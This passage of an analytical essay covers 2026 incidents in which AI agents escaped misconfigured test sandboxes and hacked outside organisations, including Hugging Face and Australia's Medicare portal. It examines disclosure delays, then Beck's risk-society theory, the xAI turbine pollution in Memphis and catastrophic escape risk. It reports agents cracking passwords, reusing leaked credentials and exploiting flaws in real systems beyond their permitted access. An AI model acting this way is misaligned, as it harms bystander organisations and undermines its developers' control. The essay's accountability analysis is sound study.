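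Neither OpenAI nor Services Australia, the agency responsible for Medicare, noticed the breach at first. OpenAI found it only because the Hugging Face attack had led the company to review its agents' past activity. Its security team had recorded the breach by 12 August. At 2.42 a.m. on 10 September, OpenAI emailed a Services Australia mailbox where the public can report security flaws. Staff saw the message the following afternoon, in a daily check. They confirmed the flaw on 15 September and, according to Asianet Newsable's *OpenAI AI Agent Breaches Australia's Medicare Portal, Accesses Non-Public Files*, reported the matter that day to the cybersecurity centre of the Australian Signals Directorate, an intelligence agency. The prime minister's office learned of the breach nine days after OpenAI's email. Prime Minister Anthony Albanese told reporters about it in New York on 23 September,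 when it was already 24 September in Australia.

The disclosure lag was 83 days in Australian time. The figure most often given is 84 days, which counts from 18 June, an American date, to 10 September, an Australian one. OpenAI had no record of the breach for the first 54 days, then knew about it for 29 days before Australia did. The public waited another 14 days while the government investigated, which brings the total to 97. The tabled messages show that officials worried during those 14 days that OpenAI might announce the breach before they were ready.

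ITPro's *Australian prime minister says OpenAI took ‘way too long’* reported that OpenAI told the government it had spent the 29 days "validating and investigating the facts". Some checking was reasonable, since a false alarm would have wasted the agency's time. But in July the company had contacted Hugging Face within about a day of the first alert, while its investigation was still at an early stage. By then Hugging Face had announced the attack and was looking for the culprit, whereas no one in Australia knew there was anything to ask about. That difference may explain the slower notice better than the need to validate facts does.

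Albanese also called the manner of notification unacceptable. He acknowledged that the government's own systems had not detected the breach and wanted investigators to find out why, according to Cyprus Mail's *OpenAI agent hacks Australian government health portal* (2026).

OpenAI said the agent had seen aggregate health statistics and internal file names. In its email to the agency, it added that the agent had read parts of the program files and settings and left a small test file on the server. SBS News' *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals* (2026) quoted the prime minister as saying that no personal information appeared to have been accessed. Information Age's *OpenAI agent hacks Medicare web portal* quoted his deputy, Richard Marles, as calling the impact "relatively minor". The cost fell mainly on the Australian public, which funds the forensic investigation, the government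 taskforce and the transfer of the data from an outdated system to a safer one. However, the agency also learned from OpenAI's email about a hole in the outdated system that a malicious hacker could also have used.

### The breaches by Anthropic's models

Anthropic announced its Claude models' breaches on 30 July, nine days after OpenAI's first statement, according to Boston 25 News' *A timeline of developments in AI safety*. Anadolu Agency reported in *Anthropic says Claude models breached 3 organizations during cybersecurity tests* (2026) that the tests behind the breaches dated back to April and that a malicious software package from one of the models had run on 15 systems.

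OpenAI's agents had got around barriers. Boston 25 News and Tom's Guide's *AI agents are going rogue* report that Anthropic, Meta and Google each blamed a misconfigured test environment that was connected to the internet. They also report that Meta admitted its breach on 5 August, and that Google confirmed three breaches from May on 18 September, after a newspaper had inquired. The difference in cause matters for deciding what to repair, but it makes little difference to an organisation whose systems a model has entered.

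Several dates in Anthropic's case are unknown, including when the company discovered the breaches and when it told the three organisations. If the first breach took place in April, the public heard of it between 91 and 120 days later. To judge Anthropic's conduct, it is more important to know how much of that time passed before the company itself knew.

### The dates and damage compared

| | Hugging Face | Medicare portal (Australian dates) | Three organisations breached by Anthropic's models |
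|---|---|---|---|
| Date of the event | 11–13 July | 19 June (18 June in the US) | During tests going back to April; exact dates unknown |
| When the laboratory learned | First alert on 19 July; link to Hugging Face on 20 July | By 12 August | Unknown |
| When the victim learned | Found the intrusion itself by 16 July; heard from OpenAI on 20 July | Email on 10 September, seen on 11 September | Unknown |
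| When the authorities learned | Hugging Face told law enforcement; date unknown | Signals Directorate on 15 September | Unknown |
| When the public learned | 16 July from Hugging Face; 21 July from OpenAI | 24 September | 30 July |
| Who disclosed it first | The victim | The Australian prime minister | The laboratory |
| Known damage | Code run on 41 servers; credentials and some internal data taken; four private repositories copied | Non-public statistics, file names and settings read; a test file written | Three organisations breached; a malicious package ran on 15 systems |
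| Who bore it | Hugging Face, which rebuilt systems; smaller intrusions on customers of two other firms | Services Australia and the taxpayer | The three organisations; costs unknown |
| Lag from event to the laboratory's notice to the victim | 9 days from the first day of the intrusion | 83 days | Unknown |
| Lag from event to public | 5 days (Hugging Face); 10 days (OpenAI) | 97 days | 91–120 days if the first breach was in April |

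The delay before the public was told was shortest for the attack on Hugging Face, which had the skill to catch the intruder and was free to publish at once. Hugging Face is a technology company and used its own AI to analyse the attack, which few organisations could do. Services Australia has a round-the-clock security centre, but it still learned of its breach from the company whose agent had committed it.

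### The Australian hearing of 6 October

Less than two weeks after Albanese's announcement, a parliamentary inquiry into AI questioned OpenAI in Sydney. Sam Altman declined to appear and sent Jason Kwon, the company's chief strategy officer, who opened with an apology. "Our response here was not good enough," he said, as quoted in The Straits Times' *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare*. He added that the company had learned "that it is better to inform, even with partial information". OpenAI thereby gave up the defence that it had needed the extra weeks to establish the facts.

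Kwon said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately and keep them informed. It was reviewing its agents' tests back to November 2025 for other breaches, and would monitor the training of new models more closely. It would also support mandatory reporting of breaches, in Australia and elsewhere. He said the agent's breach of the government website was accidental and "not super sophisticated". But neither OpenAI nor the government noticed it for weeks, which makes its lack of sophistication less reassuring.

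Immediate notice would have removed most of the 29 days in which OpenAI knew and Australia did not. Only better monitoring could have shortened the 54 days before that. OpenAI has shown it can detect trouble much faster. According to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI and Anthropic are reportedly investigating tens of thousands of AI security*, when an agent in a training run got past the network filters on 20 September, the monitoring system raised an alert within 15 minutes, but the automatic shutdown then failed and the run continued for another two and a half hours.

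The undertakings in Sydney were also voluntary. After the Hugging Face attack, two members of the US Congress, Pat Ryan and Greg Casar, had written to OpenAI to ask whether it knew of similar cases. Ryan said the company refused to answer, according to a September story in Fortune (2026) about OpenAI agents that had taken over a German wiki. No American law then required OpenAI to disclose such incidents, though European rules may have. Toby Walsh, a professor of AI at the University of New South Wales, told SBS News (*'Literally terrifying': Does this 'rogue' experiment offer a glimpse of our future?*) that the public was relying on OpenAI's goodwill to learn what was happening. The Australian government has since been preparing AI safety legislation for 2027.

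### How many incidents there have been

The number of known cases grew quickly that autumn, largely because OpenAI was searching for them. In mid-September it disclosed six more incidents under its own new reporting framework, as Forlini (2026) reported in *In transparency push, OpenAI discloses six more incidents of agents going rogue*. By 26 September it had notified more than 100 organisations of unauthorised activity by its agents and was searching about 50 petabytes of data, which it expected to take months, according to a Reuters report published by Business Standard as *OpenAI alerts more than 100 organisations over rogue AI agent activity* (2026). Some of those affected ran public websites and had to clean up pages that agents had used as message boards. The harm also reached individual ChatGPT users, as OpenAI found 53 instances in which images they had supplied had ended up on image-hosting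 sites.

A much larger figure appeared on 26 September, when Mills (2026), in *Scoop*, reported for Axios that OpenAI, Anthropic and security researchers were investigating tens of thousands of security incidents. According to Tom's Hardware's summary of her report, the incidents vary in severity, and most have caused no harm in the real world. The total includes failed attempts, and some incidents came from tests in which staff deliberately pushed a model to misbehave. The figure is therefore not a count of injured outsiders, though it does suggest that the public cases are a small part of what the companies have on record.

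These figures can't establish a reliable incident rate. The incidents come from at least two companies, while the billions of test and training runs come only from OpenAI's review. The search is also unfinished, and nobody has published a common definition of an incident. Dividing the tens of thousands of incidents by those billions of runs gives roughly one in a hundred thousand. Even if that rate were correct, there could be many victims, because a laboratory carries out so many runs.

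The severity of the undisclosed cases is also uncertain. In early October the Hugging Face attack was still the worst that OpenAI had found, which is mildly reassuring, but only about the records it had searched by then. Comparisons between companies are even less reliable. A laboratory that searches years of records will find more incidents than one that waits until a journalist asks, so OpenAI's longer list does not prove that its agents break into other people's systems more often than those of Anthropic, Meta or Google.

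## Beck's account of how risks are distributed

The organisations that AI agents broke into in 2026 had no part in the tests that led to the break-ins. Ulrich Beck, a German sociologist, thought that harm to bystanders as a by-product of technical progress would become a central source of conflict in rich societies. He set out the theory in *Risk Society* (1986 in German, 1992 in English), taking most of his examples from chemicals and nuclear power. He also claimed that these hazards sooner or later reach everyone, including the people who make them. If that holds for AI, the laboratories have a selfish reason to be careful. Beck's critics think that harm mostly falls on people with little money or power, in which case outsiders need some other protection.

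### The argument of *Risk Society*

In *On the Logic of Wealth Distribution and Risk Distribution*, the book's opening chapter, Beck (1992) argues that the factories, farms and power stations that create wealth also create hazards through their normal operation. He contrasts these hazards with earlier dangers. Columbus took a personal risk when he sailed, and medieval streets stank because cities had too little sanitation, whereas modern pollution comes from producing too much. While people were hungry, they tolerated the side effects of production in order to escape poverty. Once higher productivity and the welfare state had reduced that need, the side effects became harder to excuse.

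People can tell without an expert that they are hungry, but they cannot see or taste radioactivity, or pesticide in breast milk, so they learn of these hazards only through instruments and the specialists who read them. Once a substance has been measured, someone must still trace it to an industry and decide how much of it is tolerable, and that decision depends on values as well as science. Whoever does this work has power over the people who live with the hazard. Beck calls the rules that settle disputes over these questions "relations of definition".

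Expert findings can also hide unequal exposure. Beck quotes a German expert council, which reported in 1985 that the population's exposure to lead was "not dangerous on average" and, in the next sentence, that children living near industrial emitters sometimes had dangerous concentrations. Beck remarks that if two men have two apples and one man eats both, they have eaten one each on average. He similarly criticizes safety limits for single pollutants, because people take in many pollutants at once and the small doses may add up.

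Societies now argue about who must bear hazards as well as who gets wealth. Beck calls a person's exposure to hazards a risk position, as distinct from a class position. People try to acquire wealth, but they try to avoid hazards, deny them or pass them on. The two positions also create different relations between people. An owner has property that others lack, but a person poisoned by a factory takes nothing from a healthy neighbour, who may be poisoned next. Beck therefore expected shared fear to unite people across classes, though he wondered whether it could hold a political movement together. He wrote that West Germany had only begun this change in the early 1970s, and that the old conflicts over wealth continued alongside the new ones.

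Beck's slogan was "poverty is hierarchic, smog is democratic", but he was more cautious in the pages before it. He wrote that wealth collects at the top and risks at the bottom, that cheap housing near industry gets constant pollution, and that people with money can buy some safety. He thought that avoiding risks would become harder as hazards multiplied. A well-informed shopper can avoid liver that is high in lead, but rich and poor households draw water from the same pipe and breathe the same air.

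Beck calls the return of hazards to their makers the boomerang effect. West German farmers raised their use of artificial fertiliser from 143 to 378 kilograms per hectare between 1951 and 1983. Harvests grew more slowly than spending on chemicals, and their soil lost fertility. A hazard can also return as a financial loss. Land prices fall where a company plans a power plant, and owners of poisoned farmland still own it but cannot sell it. Counting financial losses makes the theory easier to defend, because a company can lose money and public trust over a hazard that never affects its executives' health. It also weakens the theory, because a company can insure against a financial loss, pass it on to customers or afford to bear it.

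### Whether money still buys safety

Mythen (2005), in *From 'Goods' to 'Bads'?*, argues that exposure to harm still depends on wealth. Beck's boomerang "rarely returns to the pitcher", he writes, because money still governs where people live and what they can do to protect themselves. One of his examples is New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina, where poor residents, most of them African-American, had no transport to leave the city. He also quotes Alan Scott, who answered Beck's slogan that smog is democratic by arguing that smog is just as hierarchical as poverty as long as some places have less of it.

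Katrina is an awkward example, because Beck had set natural disasters apart from the hazards that industry creates. Scott's reply is more damaging because it uses Beck's own case and relies only on the fact that air quality differs between districts. Mythen also objects that Beck draws on a few extreme cases, such as nuclear accidents and genetic technology, and treats them as typical of all risk, which mixes measurable dangers with hypothetical ones. This criticism is fair, though Mythen's own discussion of who gets hurt also relies on examples and other theorists' arguments and gives no exposure data.

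He also doubts that the theory fits poorer countries. He quotes figures showing that at the end of the 1990s, 841 million people were malnourished and 1.3 billion had no safe drinking water. He suggests that a politics centred on technological risk may look decadent to these people. Beck had partly foreseen this objection. He limited his claim about fading scarcity to Western welfare states, and he described how companies moved dangerous industries to poor countries. His main example was Bhopal, the Indian city where a toxic cloud from a chemical factory killed thousands of people in 1984. He also explained that a poor country might accept such factories because hunger is much easier to see than the effects of a pesticide.

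Beck's argument is weak where it moves from Bhopal to a danger that all countries share. He says that exported pesticides return to rich countries in fruit, cacao beans and tea. That may be true, but a trace of pesticide in tea drunk in Germany is a tiny harm compared with a death in Bhopal, so a hazard can return to the countries that produced it and still do nearly all its damage elsewhere.

Beck's critics showed that class still matters. Dean Curran, a sociologist at the University of Calgary, goes further in *Risk society and the distribution of bads* (2013), arguing that class matters more as risks grow. Beck could dismiss class only because he pictured risk as one undifferentiated catastrophe. Most risks come in degrees, so richer people can take the safer positions and leave the others to poorer people. If the air is equally clean all over a city, a richer family gains no health advantage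 over a poorer one from its choice of district. If half the city then becomes badly polluted, the same difference in income may decide which family's children get asthma.

Curran later compared groups' exposure to risk with what they gain from it. In *Risk Mismatches and Inequalities* (2021), he says that a group has an advantageous "risk mismatch" when its share of the benefits from a risky activity exceeds its share of the damage. Senior bankers before the 2008 crisis are one example, because they earned money from creating financial risk whether or not the eventual owners of the assets lost money. The oil and gas industry is another. In Canada, mining, quarrying, oil and gas employed 1.1 per cent of workers in 2011 but supplied 7.1 per cent of the people in the top one per cent of incomes, up from 2.5 per cent in 1991. A group can have an advantageous mismatch even if outsiders also benefit,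 as nearly everyone does from using fuel. The idea is still hard to apply with precision, since Curran concedes that he cannot yet define separate "risk-classes" or add different kinds of risk together on one scale.

In his 2013 reply to Curran, Beck no longer argued that class was fading. He accepted that inequality in exposure could be severe, but objected that "class" was too mild a word for it. He also thought that Curran looked only at individuals' chances in life and overlooked risks to whole systems, in which states, science, companies, the media and the law all play a part. Curran (2018), in *Beck's creative challenge to class analysis*, describes this as a path from rejecting class to discovering risk-class. Beck had retreated considerably from the slogan about smog, but his point about whole systems still holds, because it is much harder to move away from the failure of a banking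 system or a power grid than from a chimney.

The dispute therefore depends on whether a hazard comes in degrees and whether people can pay to be further from it. The hazards that AI laboratories create differ widely in both respects.

### Local risk: the turbines near Memphis

Air pollution is the most direct test, since smog was Beck's own example. xAI, Elon Musk's AI company and now part of SpaceX, has used gas turbines to power its Colossus data centres in Memphis, Tennessee. According to the Southern Environmental Law Center, as reported in International Business Times' *xAI's Memphis Data Center Sparks Outrage Over Unpermitted Gas Turbines*, Colossus 1 opened in South Memphis in June 2024 with as many as 35 turbines that had no air permits. The centre says xAI removed the unpermitted turbines there only after the centre threatened in June 2025 to sue on behalf of the NAACP, a civil-rights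 organisation.

Colossus 2 is also in Memphis, but its power plant is just across the state line in Southaven, Mississippi. *xAI loses bid to dismiss NAACP lawsuit over Mississippi gas turbines* (Stan, 2026) reports that Mississippi's environmental regulator told xAI in July 2025 that the plant's turbines would need no permits, because each sat on a trailer, which made it "mobile", and would stay for less than a year. Truthout's *Federal Judge Denies Motion by xAI to Dismiss NAACP Lawsuit* reports that the federal Environmental Protection Agency said the opposite in January 2026.

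In March the state gave the company a permit for 41 permanent turbines. By July it had also installed 59 without federal permits, according to communications between xAI and regulators reviewed in Reuters' *Pollution from Musk's unpermitted xAI power project hits hardest in Black communities* (2026). The company then said it would need a year to remove the unpermitted turbines (Campbell, 2026, *SpaceXAI says it will take a year to fully remove unpermitted gas*). Skidmore (2026), in *Tennessee Valley Authority Connects SpaceX's 1.2GW Colossus 2 Data Center*, reports that 69 are due for removal and that Mississippi upheld the permit for the other 41 in November. Around the end of November, the region's public electricity utility connected Colossus 2 to the grid. Musk said the connection would supply almost a gigawatt, but the utility did not confirm that figure.

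The NAACP sued on 14 April 2026 under the Clean Air Act, which lets private citizens enforce its rules in court. The group wants pollution controls and penalties of up to $124,426 a day for each violation, and in May it asked the judge to halt the turbines while the case continues. In June the US Justice Department asked the court to dismiss the suit. The department argues that only the executive branch may decide whether to enforce the law, as Jones (2026) explains in *xAI Citizen Suit Tests Clean Air Act Claims*. A programme at Harvard Law School described the department's request as the first of its kind in a private Clean Air Act case.

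Judge Debra Brown refused that request on 19 October, and on 30 October she refused xAI's own motion to dismiss. She accepted that the state regulator had told xAI its view, but held that the view did not bind the court and that the turbines were not mobile sources. The rulings let the case proceed but do not establish that xAI broke the law, and she had not yet decided whether to halt the turbines when she issued the second, according to The Vanguard USA's *Judge keeps NAACP suit over xAI Colossus 2 turbines alive*.

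The figures for the pollution describe different things. Lawyers and regulators often use a plant's potential emissions, the amount it could emit in a year, because permit rules depend on that amount. Tom's Hardware's *SpaceX loses bid to dismiss lawsuit over xAI data center pollution* gives a much higher figure for potential emissions than the NAACP's complaint. The only figure here based on observation comes from researchers who used a NASA satellite, as Myers reports in *Study: Southaven Power Plant Emissions 19 Times Permit Level*.

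| Figure | Site | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Over 2,000 tons of nitrogen oxides a year | Colossus 1, at least 35 turbines | Potential emissions, claimed by the law centre |
| About 1,700 tons of nitrogen oxides, 180 of fine particles and 19 of formaldehyde a year | Southaven, 27 turbines | Potential emissions, from the NAACP's complaint |
| Over 5,000 tons of nitrogen oxides and 47 of formaldehyde a year | Southaven, number of turbines unclear | Allegation that Tom's Hardware reports |
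| Nitrogen oxides about 19 times the level expected under the state permit | Southaven, average since February 2026 | Satellite estimate that Myers reports |

The satellite estimate should be compared with the state's permit cautiously, because the permit covers only the permanent plant, while the satellite observed a period in which dozens of other turbines were on the site. The permit also dates from March, a month after that period begins. Much of the excess may therefore come from turbines that the permit never covered, but it would still be pollution. None of the four figures shows what was in the air at residents' homes, or whether it made anyone ill. Memphis had a serious asthma problem before Colossus 1 opened, so linking a particular illness to the turbines would be difficult. By Beck's argument about causes, the pollution becomes a risk that someone must answer for only after experts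 have connected it to its source.

The gains go mainly to xAI's owners and customers. The Justice Department argued in court that the American military also benefits, because the Pentagon uses a version of xAI's Grok model for intelligence and targeting, but the judge considered this irrelevant to the case. Tom's Hardware's *Elon Musk's SpaceXAI suffers chemical spill at Mississippi AI data center* reports that the company also offered half-price satellite internet to people near its two Memphis data centres, and about 2,000 residents of the area took it up between late June and early September. Memphis, Tennessee, plans to spend almost $3.3 million of its revenue from Colossus 1 on housing and neighbourhoods, but the turbines for Colossus 2 are in Mississippi.

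People who live nearest the plant are the most exposed. According to the complaint, it is about half a mile from homes and a mile from an elementary school, with six public schools within two miles. Reuters reports that the pollution hits Black communities hardest. This supports Mythen's view that ethnicity still shapes people's chances, though it is evidence about race and only indirectly about wealth. Nitrogen oxides also help form smog over a wider area, so better-off districts are affected too, but they are affected less, which is enough to support Scott's objection.

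A resident who wants to avoid the pollution has to move, and by Beck's account a house near a power plant loses value. The company has more choices, since it can install pollution controls, draw on the grid or build elsewhere. Knowledge is just as unevenly distributed, since the company knew which turbines it was running, while outsiders relied on regulators' correspondence, a satellite and a journalist's drone, whose footage Simon (2026) described in *Drone Footage Shows Musk's AI Power Plant Flouting Clean Air Regulations*.

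The hazard has come back to xAI only in Beck's financial sense, through legal costs, bad publicity and turbines that it must remove. The maximum penalty for one violation lasting a year is about $45 million. A court could find many violations, so the total might be much larger, but the company has so far kept expanding during the case. Curran's account fits Memphis better than Beck's slogan does.

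### Third-party risk: organisations that the agents entered

The escaped tests of 2026 distributed harm differently. An organisation's exposure depended on whether it had a computer on the internet that seemed likely to hold something useful to an agent, such as test answers at Hugging Face or health statistics on the Medicare portal. Neither victim was poor, and their distance from a laboratory made no difference. This is close to what Beck meant when he wrote that modern hazards ignore borders.

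Some organisations were still better protected than others. Hugging Face caught its intruder, but Services Australia, a large government agency, did not. This suggests that specialised skill mattered more than a large budget, although such skill is expensive, and a small charity or town council would probably have neither. An organisation can also avoid some exposure by replacing old software or taking a system offline, but it cannot opt out of a test it has never heard of, and a public agency has to keep its website running.

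The laboratory gained most from these tests, because it learned what its models could do. The victims got some information about their weak points, which they had not asked for and might have bought more cheaply from a security firm. If the tests lead to better safeguards, customers and the public will gain too. But the organisations that paid for the clean-up will benefit from those safeguards no more than anyone else, so they face the kind of mismatch Curran describes.

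The boomerang effect was faster here than in Memphis. OpenAI's agents had taken over one of the company's own systems before they entered Hugging Face, but this interrupted the tests only briefly. OpenAI changed its practices more after the attack became public and politicians began asking questions. The company seems to have responded more to reputational damage than to damage to its computers, but the attack on Hugging Face was also much more serious than the earlier takeover, which alone could explain the change.

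### Catastrophic risk: everyone, including the makers

Nuclear war was Beck's most extreme example of the boomerang effect, because it would destroy the attacker too. Some researchers fear an AI catastrophe on the same scale, for instance if a model escaped its developer's control and people could not stop it. Nobody has observed such an event, so this example can only test the theory's reasoning. Mythen's warning against treating hypothetical dangers like measured ones fully applies here.

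Beck's slogan would be literally true of a catastrophe that killed everyone, because no amount of money would help. Most of the catastrophes that people worry about would not kill everyone, and they would harm some people more than others. An engineered disease would spread across borders, but rich countries would probably get vaccines first, and people who could work from home would meet fewer infected strangers. A long power cut would be worse for a patient who depends on a machine than for a family with a generator. Because harm in these cases comes in degrees, Curran's argument applies again.

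Even if everyone were equally exposed to a risk, they would not have equal reason for caution, because some stand to gain more than others. If a person gains *b* when a project goes well and loses *L* in a catastrophe, and the probability of catastrophe is *p*, then the gamble is in that person's narrow self-interest when (1 − *p*)*b* is larger than *pL*, or when *p* is below *b*/(*b* + *L*). If *L* is 100 for everyone, a founder who stands to gain 10 would accept a probability of up to about 9 per cent, while a farmer who stands to gain 0.1 would refuse anything above about 0.1 per cent. These numbers are invented, and real founders may also care about other people's lives, but the example shows that a founder can share a danger fully and still accept far more of it than the public would.

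Competition further weakens the boomerang effect. A farmer who stops using too much fertiliser protects his own soil, but a laboratory that stops training models gives up the gain and keeps much of the risk, because it remains exposed to whatever its rivals build. Beck attributed such hazards to markets and competition, which can produce them without malice. Unlike outsiders, AI developers can agree among themselves to slow down, and each can refuse to add to the danger. Some employees of OpenAI and Anthropic reportedly want their companies to stop training new models, which suggests that exposure to a danger influences some of the people who create it.

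Beck wrote that any probability of catastrophe, however small, is too large when one accident means annihilation. Taken literally, this would forbid any activity with the slightest chance of ending in such a disaster, including some that reduce other dangers. A defender of AI could argue that the technology might help prevent a pandemic, so giving it up also carries some probability of catastrophe. The principle is more useful as an objection to comparing risks only by their expected death tolls. A one-in-a-thousand chance of killing eight billion people has the same expected toll as the certain death of eight million, but only the first could leave no survivors to recover.

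Knowledge is unequal here too, though less simply than in Memphis. Even a laboratory with private test results does not know the probability of catastrophe, because there is no series of past cases from which to calculate it. Beck also noticed that even an accident cannot strictly refute such estimates. An engineer who said that a reactor would fail once in a million years can say, after it fails, that this was the one time. Outsiders who want to judge a laboratory's estimate would therefore have to examine the tests and reasoning behind it before any accident, and the laboratory holds both.

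## How responsibility for a risk gets lost

OpenAI admitted that its agents had broken into Hugging Face and the Medicare portal, so nobody disputed who had caused the harm, but it was much less clear who could hold the company accountable. Beck uses the term "organised irresponsibility" for arrangements under which people know that an activity produces hazards, but nobody can hold a particular person or body responsible. He developed the idea in *Gegengifte* ("antidotes"), published in 1988 and later in English as *Ecological Politics in an Age of Risk*.

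### Organised irresponsibility

Beck used the term for something more ordinary than the negligence or conspiracy it suggests. In 2009, he explained in *Critical Theory of World Risk Society* that he had worked it out in an argument with another German sociologist, Niklas Luhmann. Luhmann saw modern society as a set of separate systems, each of which handles problems only in its own terms. The economy deals in prices, politics in majorities, law in guilt and science in truth. Beck accepted much of this description but thought Luhmann had used it to explain the dangers away.

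In Beck's version, scientists do not answer for the uses of their work, businesses answer only implicitly, and politicians have to make the outcome acceptable to the public. Responsibility is scattered among them, and a large hazard comes from all of them together, so it can arise even when each does its own job properly. Beck distinguished *Zuständigkeit*, being in charge of something, from *Unzurechenbarkeit*, which here means that nobody can attribute the result to you. An institution can have both at once, which he called "responsibility as impunity". He later applied the idea to global financial markets, where competition leaves no single firm strong enough to redirect the flow of money.

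Responsibility for pollution can get lost in court in the same way. Suppose that three glass factories in a valley each add 30 units of a pollutant to the air, and that people fall ill once the level passes 50. The total is 90, so people fall ill. If a judge asks whether they would have stayed healthy without the first factory, the answer is no, because the other two still add 60 units. The same is true of the second and third factories, so all three are cleared. A fourth factory of the same kind would make the air worse, but it would also strengthen each owner's defence, because the other three would still add 90 units.

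Legal emission limits also help the owners. If the state allows each factory 40 units, every factory can obey the law, and the poisoning they cause together is legal. Beck objected that such limits restrain emissions but also mean that whatever stays below them officially counts as harmless. This criticism applies more to badly drawn limits than to limits as such, since a regulator could cap the total for the whole valley.

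Lau (1992), in *Social Conflicts about the Definition of Risks*, adds that scientific findings about causes cannot settle on their own who is responsible for a hazard. Someone has to decide where the explanation begins and stops, often on practical grounds. That decision can place responsibility on many small firms, their customers or one big company. Traffic fumes, for example, can be blamed on many drivers or on a few manufacturers.

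### Who sets the terms

Organised irresponsibility rests on what Beck called the relations of definition, the rules for disputes about hazards. He set them out as questions: who decides what counts as harmful, who has to prove it and to whom, what proof is sufficient when experts disagree, and who decides on compensation for the people affected.

A closed laboratory usually answers most of these questions itself. It sets the threshold at which a model counts as dangerous, sometimes under a statute that leaves the definition to the company. It runs the test or pays someone to run it, keeps the records and judges whether the model has passed. Outsiders who suspect harm need those records to prove it. People who were harmed could still win compensation in court, but they would first have to learn that something had happened.

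The threshold also works much like a legal limit on a factory's emissions. Once a model has scored below it, the company can describe any later accident as the unforeseeable failure of a model that passed. But a government sets the factory's limit, and an inspector can measure the air outside the fence, whereas nobody can measure an unreleased model from outside the company.

This arrangement has practical reasons behind it. Laboratories understand their own models better than most regulators do, and some publish results that embarrass them, as OpenAI did in its report on the Hugging Face attack. But even an honest company is judging itself, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether its judgment is honest.

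### Four laboratories and one contractor

Responsibility is harder to trace when a laboratory hires another company to run the test. Irregular, a Tel Aviv company, tests models for OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Meta. It builds closed environments, known as sandboxes, in which a model can try to hack imaginary organisations. It had about 35 employees in August 2026 and had earlier been valued at $450 million, according to Globes' *Israeli AI testing startup makes CNBC headlines*. In several of its tests that year, the sandbox was unintentionally connected to the internet.

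Google's Gemini took such a test in May. According to Engadget's *Google Gemini also escaped its testing environment and hacked three companies*, the model had to get information from a fictional company that happened to share its name with a real one. In one run it cracked a password and entered the real company's service. In two others it searched the web for the name, found login details that other companies had left in public repositories, and used them to get into those companies' systems. Google said in each case the model stopped when it realised the systems were real.

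*Meta AI model accessed internet, hacked outside firm during testing* (Griffin and Metz) reports that Meta's model Muse Spark 1.1 exploited a security flaw in an outside service. *An AI model from Meta also hacked another company during testing* (Gold, 2026) cites a report that the model also changed the victim's internal system. Meta said it had learned of the breach from Irregular and would publish a full retrospective once it had the facts.

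*Meta AI model hacks outside company during security test* (Hamit, 2026) describes similar incidents involving the other two clients. Anthropic found its three breaches by reviewing 141,006 test runs. In an incident separate from the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI's model attacked a real website with the same name as its fictional target. Bloomberg's *Firm Tied to Some OpenAI, Anthropic AI Hacks Blames ‘Error’* reports that Irregular's chief executive, Dan Lahav, gave his own explanation at a London conference in November.

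| Party | What it said went wrong | What it said about the model or the harm | Reported by |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meta | "A misconfiguration by Irregular" gave the model internet access | The model then exploited a flaw in another company's service | Gold |
| Google | Irregular had misconfigured the test environment | No misalignment, because Gemini stopped by itself, and no harm to the companies | Engadget |
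| Anthropic | A "misunderstanding between our evaluation partner and us" | No evidence that Claude pursued goals of its own | Griffin and Metz; Hamit |
| OpenAI | A "misconfiguration" in the test environment | The model used a basic flaw in the website and made no sophisticated escape | Griffin and Metz; Hamit |
| Irregular in August | The same "evaluation-environment issue" at Meta and Anthropic | No sandbox escape and "no current open issues" | Gold |
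| Irregular in November | Human error and time pressure | The models had not subverted any safeguards | Bloomberg |

The parties broadly agree about the cause, and the contractor has accepted that the error was its own. In the valley with three glassworks, the judge asks whether the harm would have happened without a given factory, and has to clear all three because it would have. Asking the same question here implicates nearly everyone. If Irregular had closed the connection, the models could not have reached the internet. Experts told CNBC, according to Globes, that somebody watching the traffic could have stopped the test in time. If the models had checked whether their targets were real before attacking, they would have left them alone. Each party can therefore correctly point to someone else's mistake.

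The answer to Lau's question about where to stop the explanation affects who gets the blame. If the explanation stops at the network settings, the blame stays with Irregular. But Lahav also mentioned time pressure, which may have come from the laboratories' release schedules, Irregular's small staff or both. The laboratories chose the contractor and supplied the models, and Anthropic told Claude that it had no internet access. Heather Adkins, Google's vice-president of security engineering, said the incident showed why developers need to train advanced systems to operate responsibly, according to Gulf News' *Google Gemini breached three companies during cybersecurity test*. Because the laboratory does that training, her statement puts part of the responsibility back on it.

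Google also judged for itself how serious its case was. It decided that the break-ins had done no damage and did not require public disclosure, and it compared them to a bug bounty, in which researchers report security flaws to an organisation. The comparison is weak because an organisation that runs a bug bounty invites the researchers and tells them what they may attack. Google did inform the three companies and the federal authorities, Gulf News reports, but it has not named the companies, so nobody else can ask them whether they agree that they suffered no harm. The companies may prefer to stay anonymous.

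The contractor's involvement made it easier to say nothing. Complex's *Google's Gemini AI Reportedly Hacked Three Companies During Security Tests* quotes Irregular's later statement that it had notified all the relevant laboratories in late July. By that account, Irregular already knew about Google when Martin (2026), in *Irregular, firm behind AI hacking incidents, won't say if there were more*, asked on 7 August whether any clients other than Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta were affected. A spokesperson declined to go into detail because the investigation was continuing. Irregular may have owed Google confidentiality, as contractors normally do, and Google saw no need to announce anything itself. Between 110 and 140 days passed before Google confirmed the break-ins.

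Accounts also differ on who first noticed the fault. *One vendor, four AI labs, one issue, seven weeks apart* (Constantin, 2026) reports that Irregular told the four laboratories in late July. Globes reports that Anthropic discovered the fault first and notified Irregular. Both can be true if Irregular then checked the tests it had run for its other clients. Lahav said in November that his company had solved the problem on "the same day where everything happened", but the break-ins took place on several dates going back to spring. He presumably meant the day Irregular learned of the fault, which had by then gone unnoticed for up to about three months.

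Irregular's co-founder Omer Nevo said that the company had lost no clients and that its relationships with them had grown stronger, according to Globes' *Israel's Irregular at center of tech giants' hacking storm*. This looks like impunity, though the laboratories may also have reasoned that a contractor that has just repaired an embarrassing fault is safer than a new one. The organisations that the models had entered had no part in the clients' decision to stay with Irregular.

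### Research on ignorance and on Beck's theory

In *Ignorance and the regulation of artificial intelligence*, the sociologists White and Lidskog (2021) offer a different explanation of why nobody can properly control or answer for AI. They argue that the people who build AI systems, like those who regulate them, only partly understand them. A large software project combines many small programs from different sources, and even well-paid engineers cannot know all of it. A neural network, the type of program behind current AI, learns patterns in training that its makers cannot simply read from it. In one of their examples, a student tried to build a model that could pick out photographs of animals, but the model learned to detect the blurred backgrounds that photographers often use.

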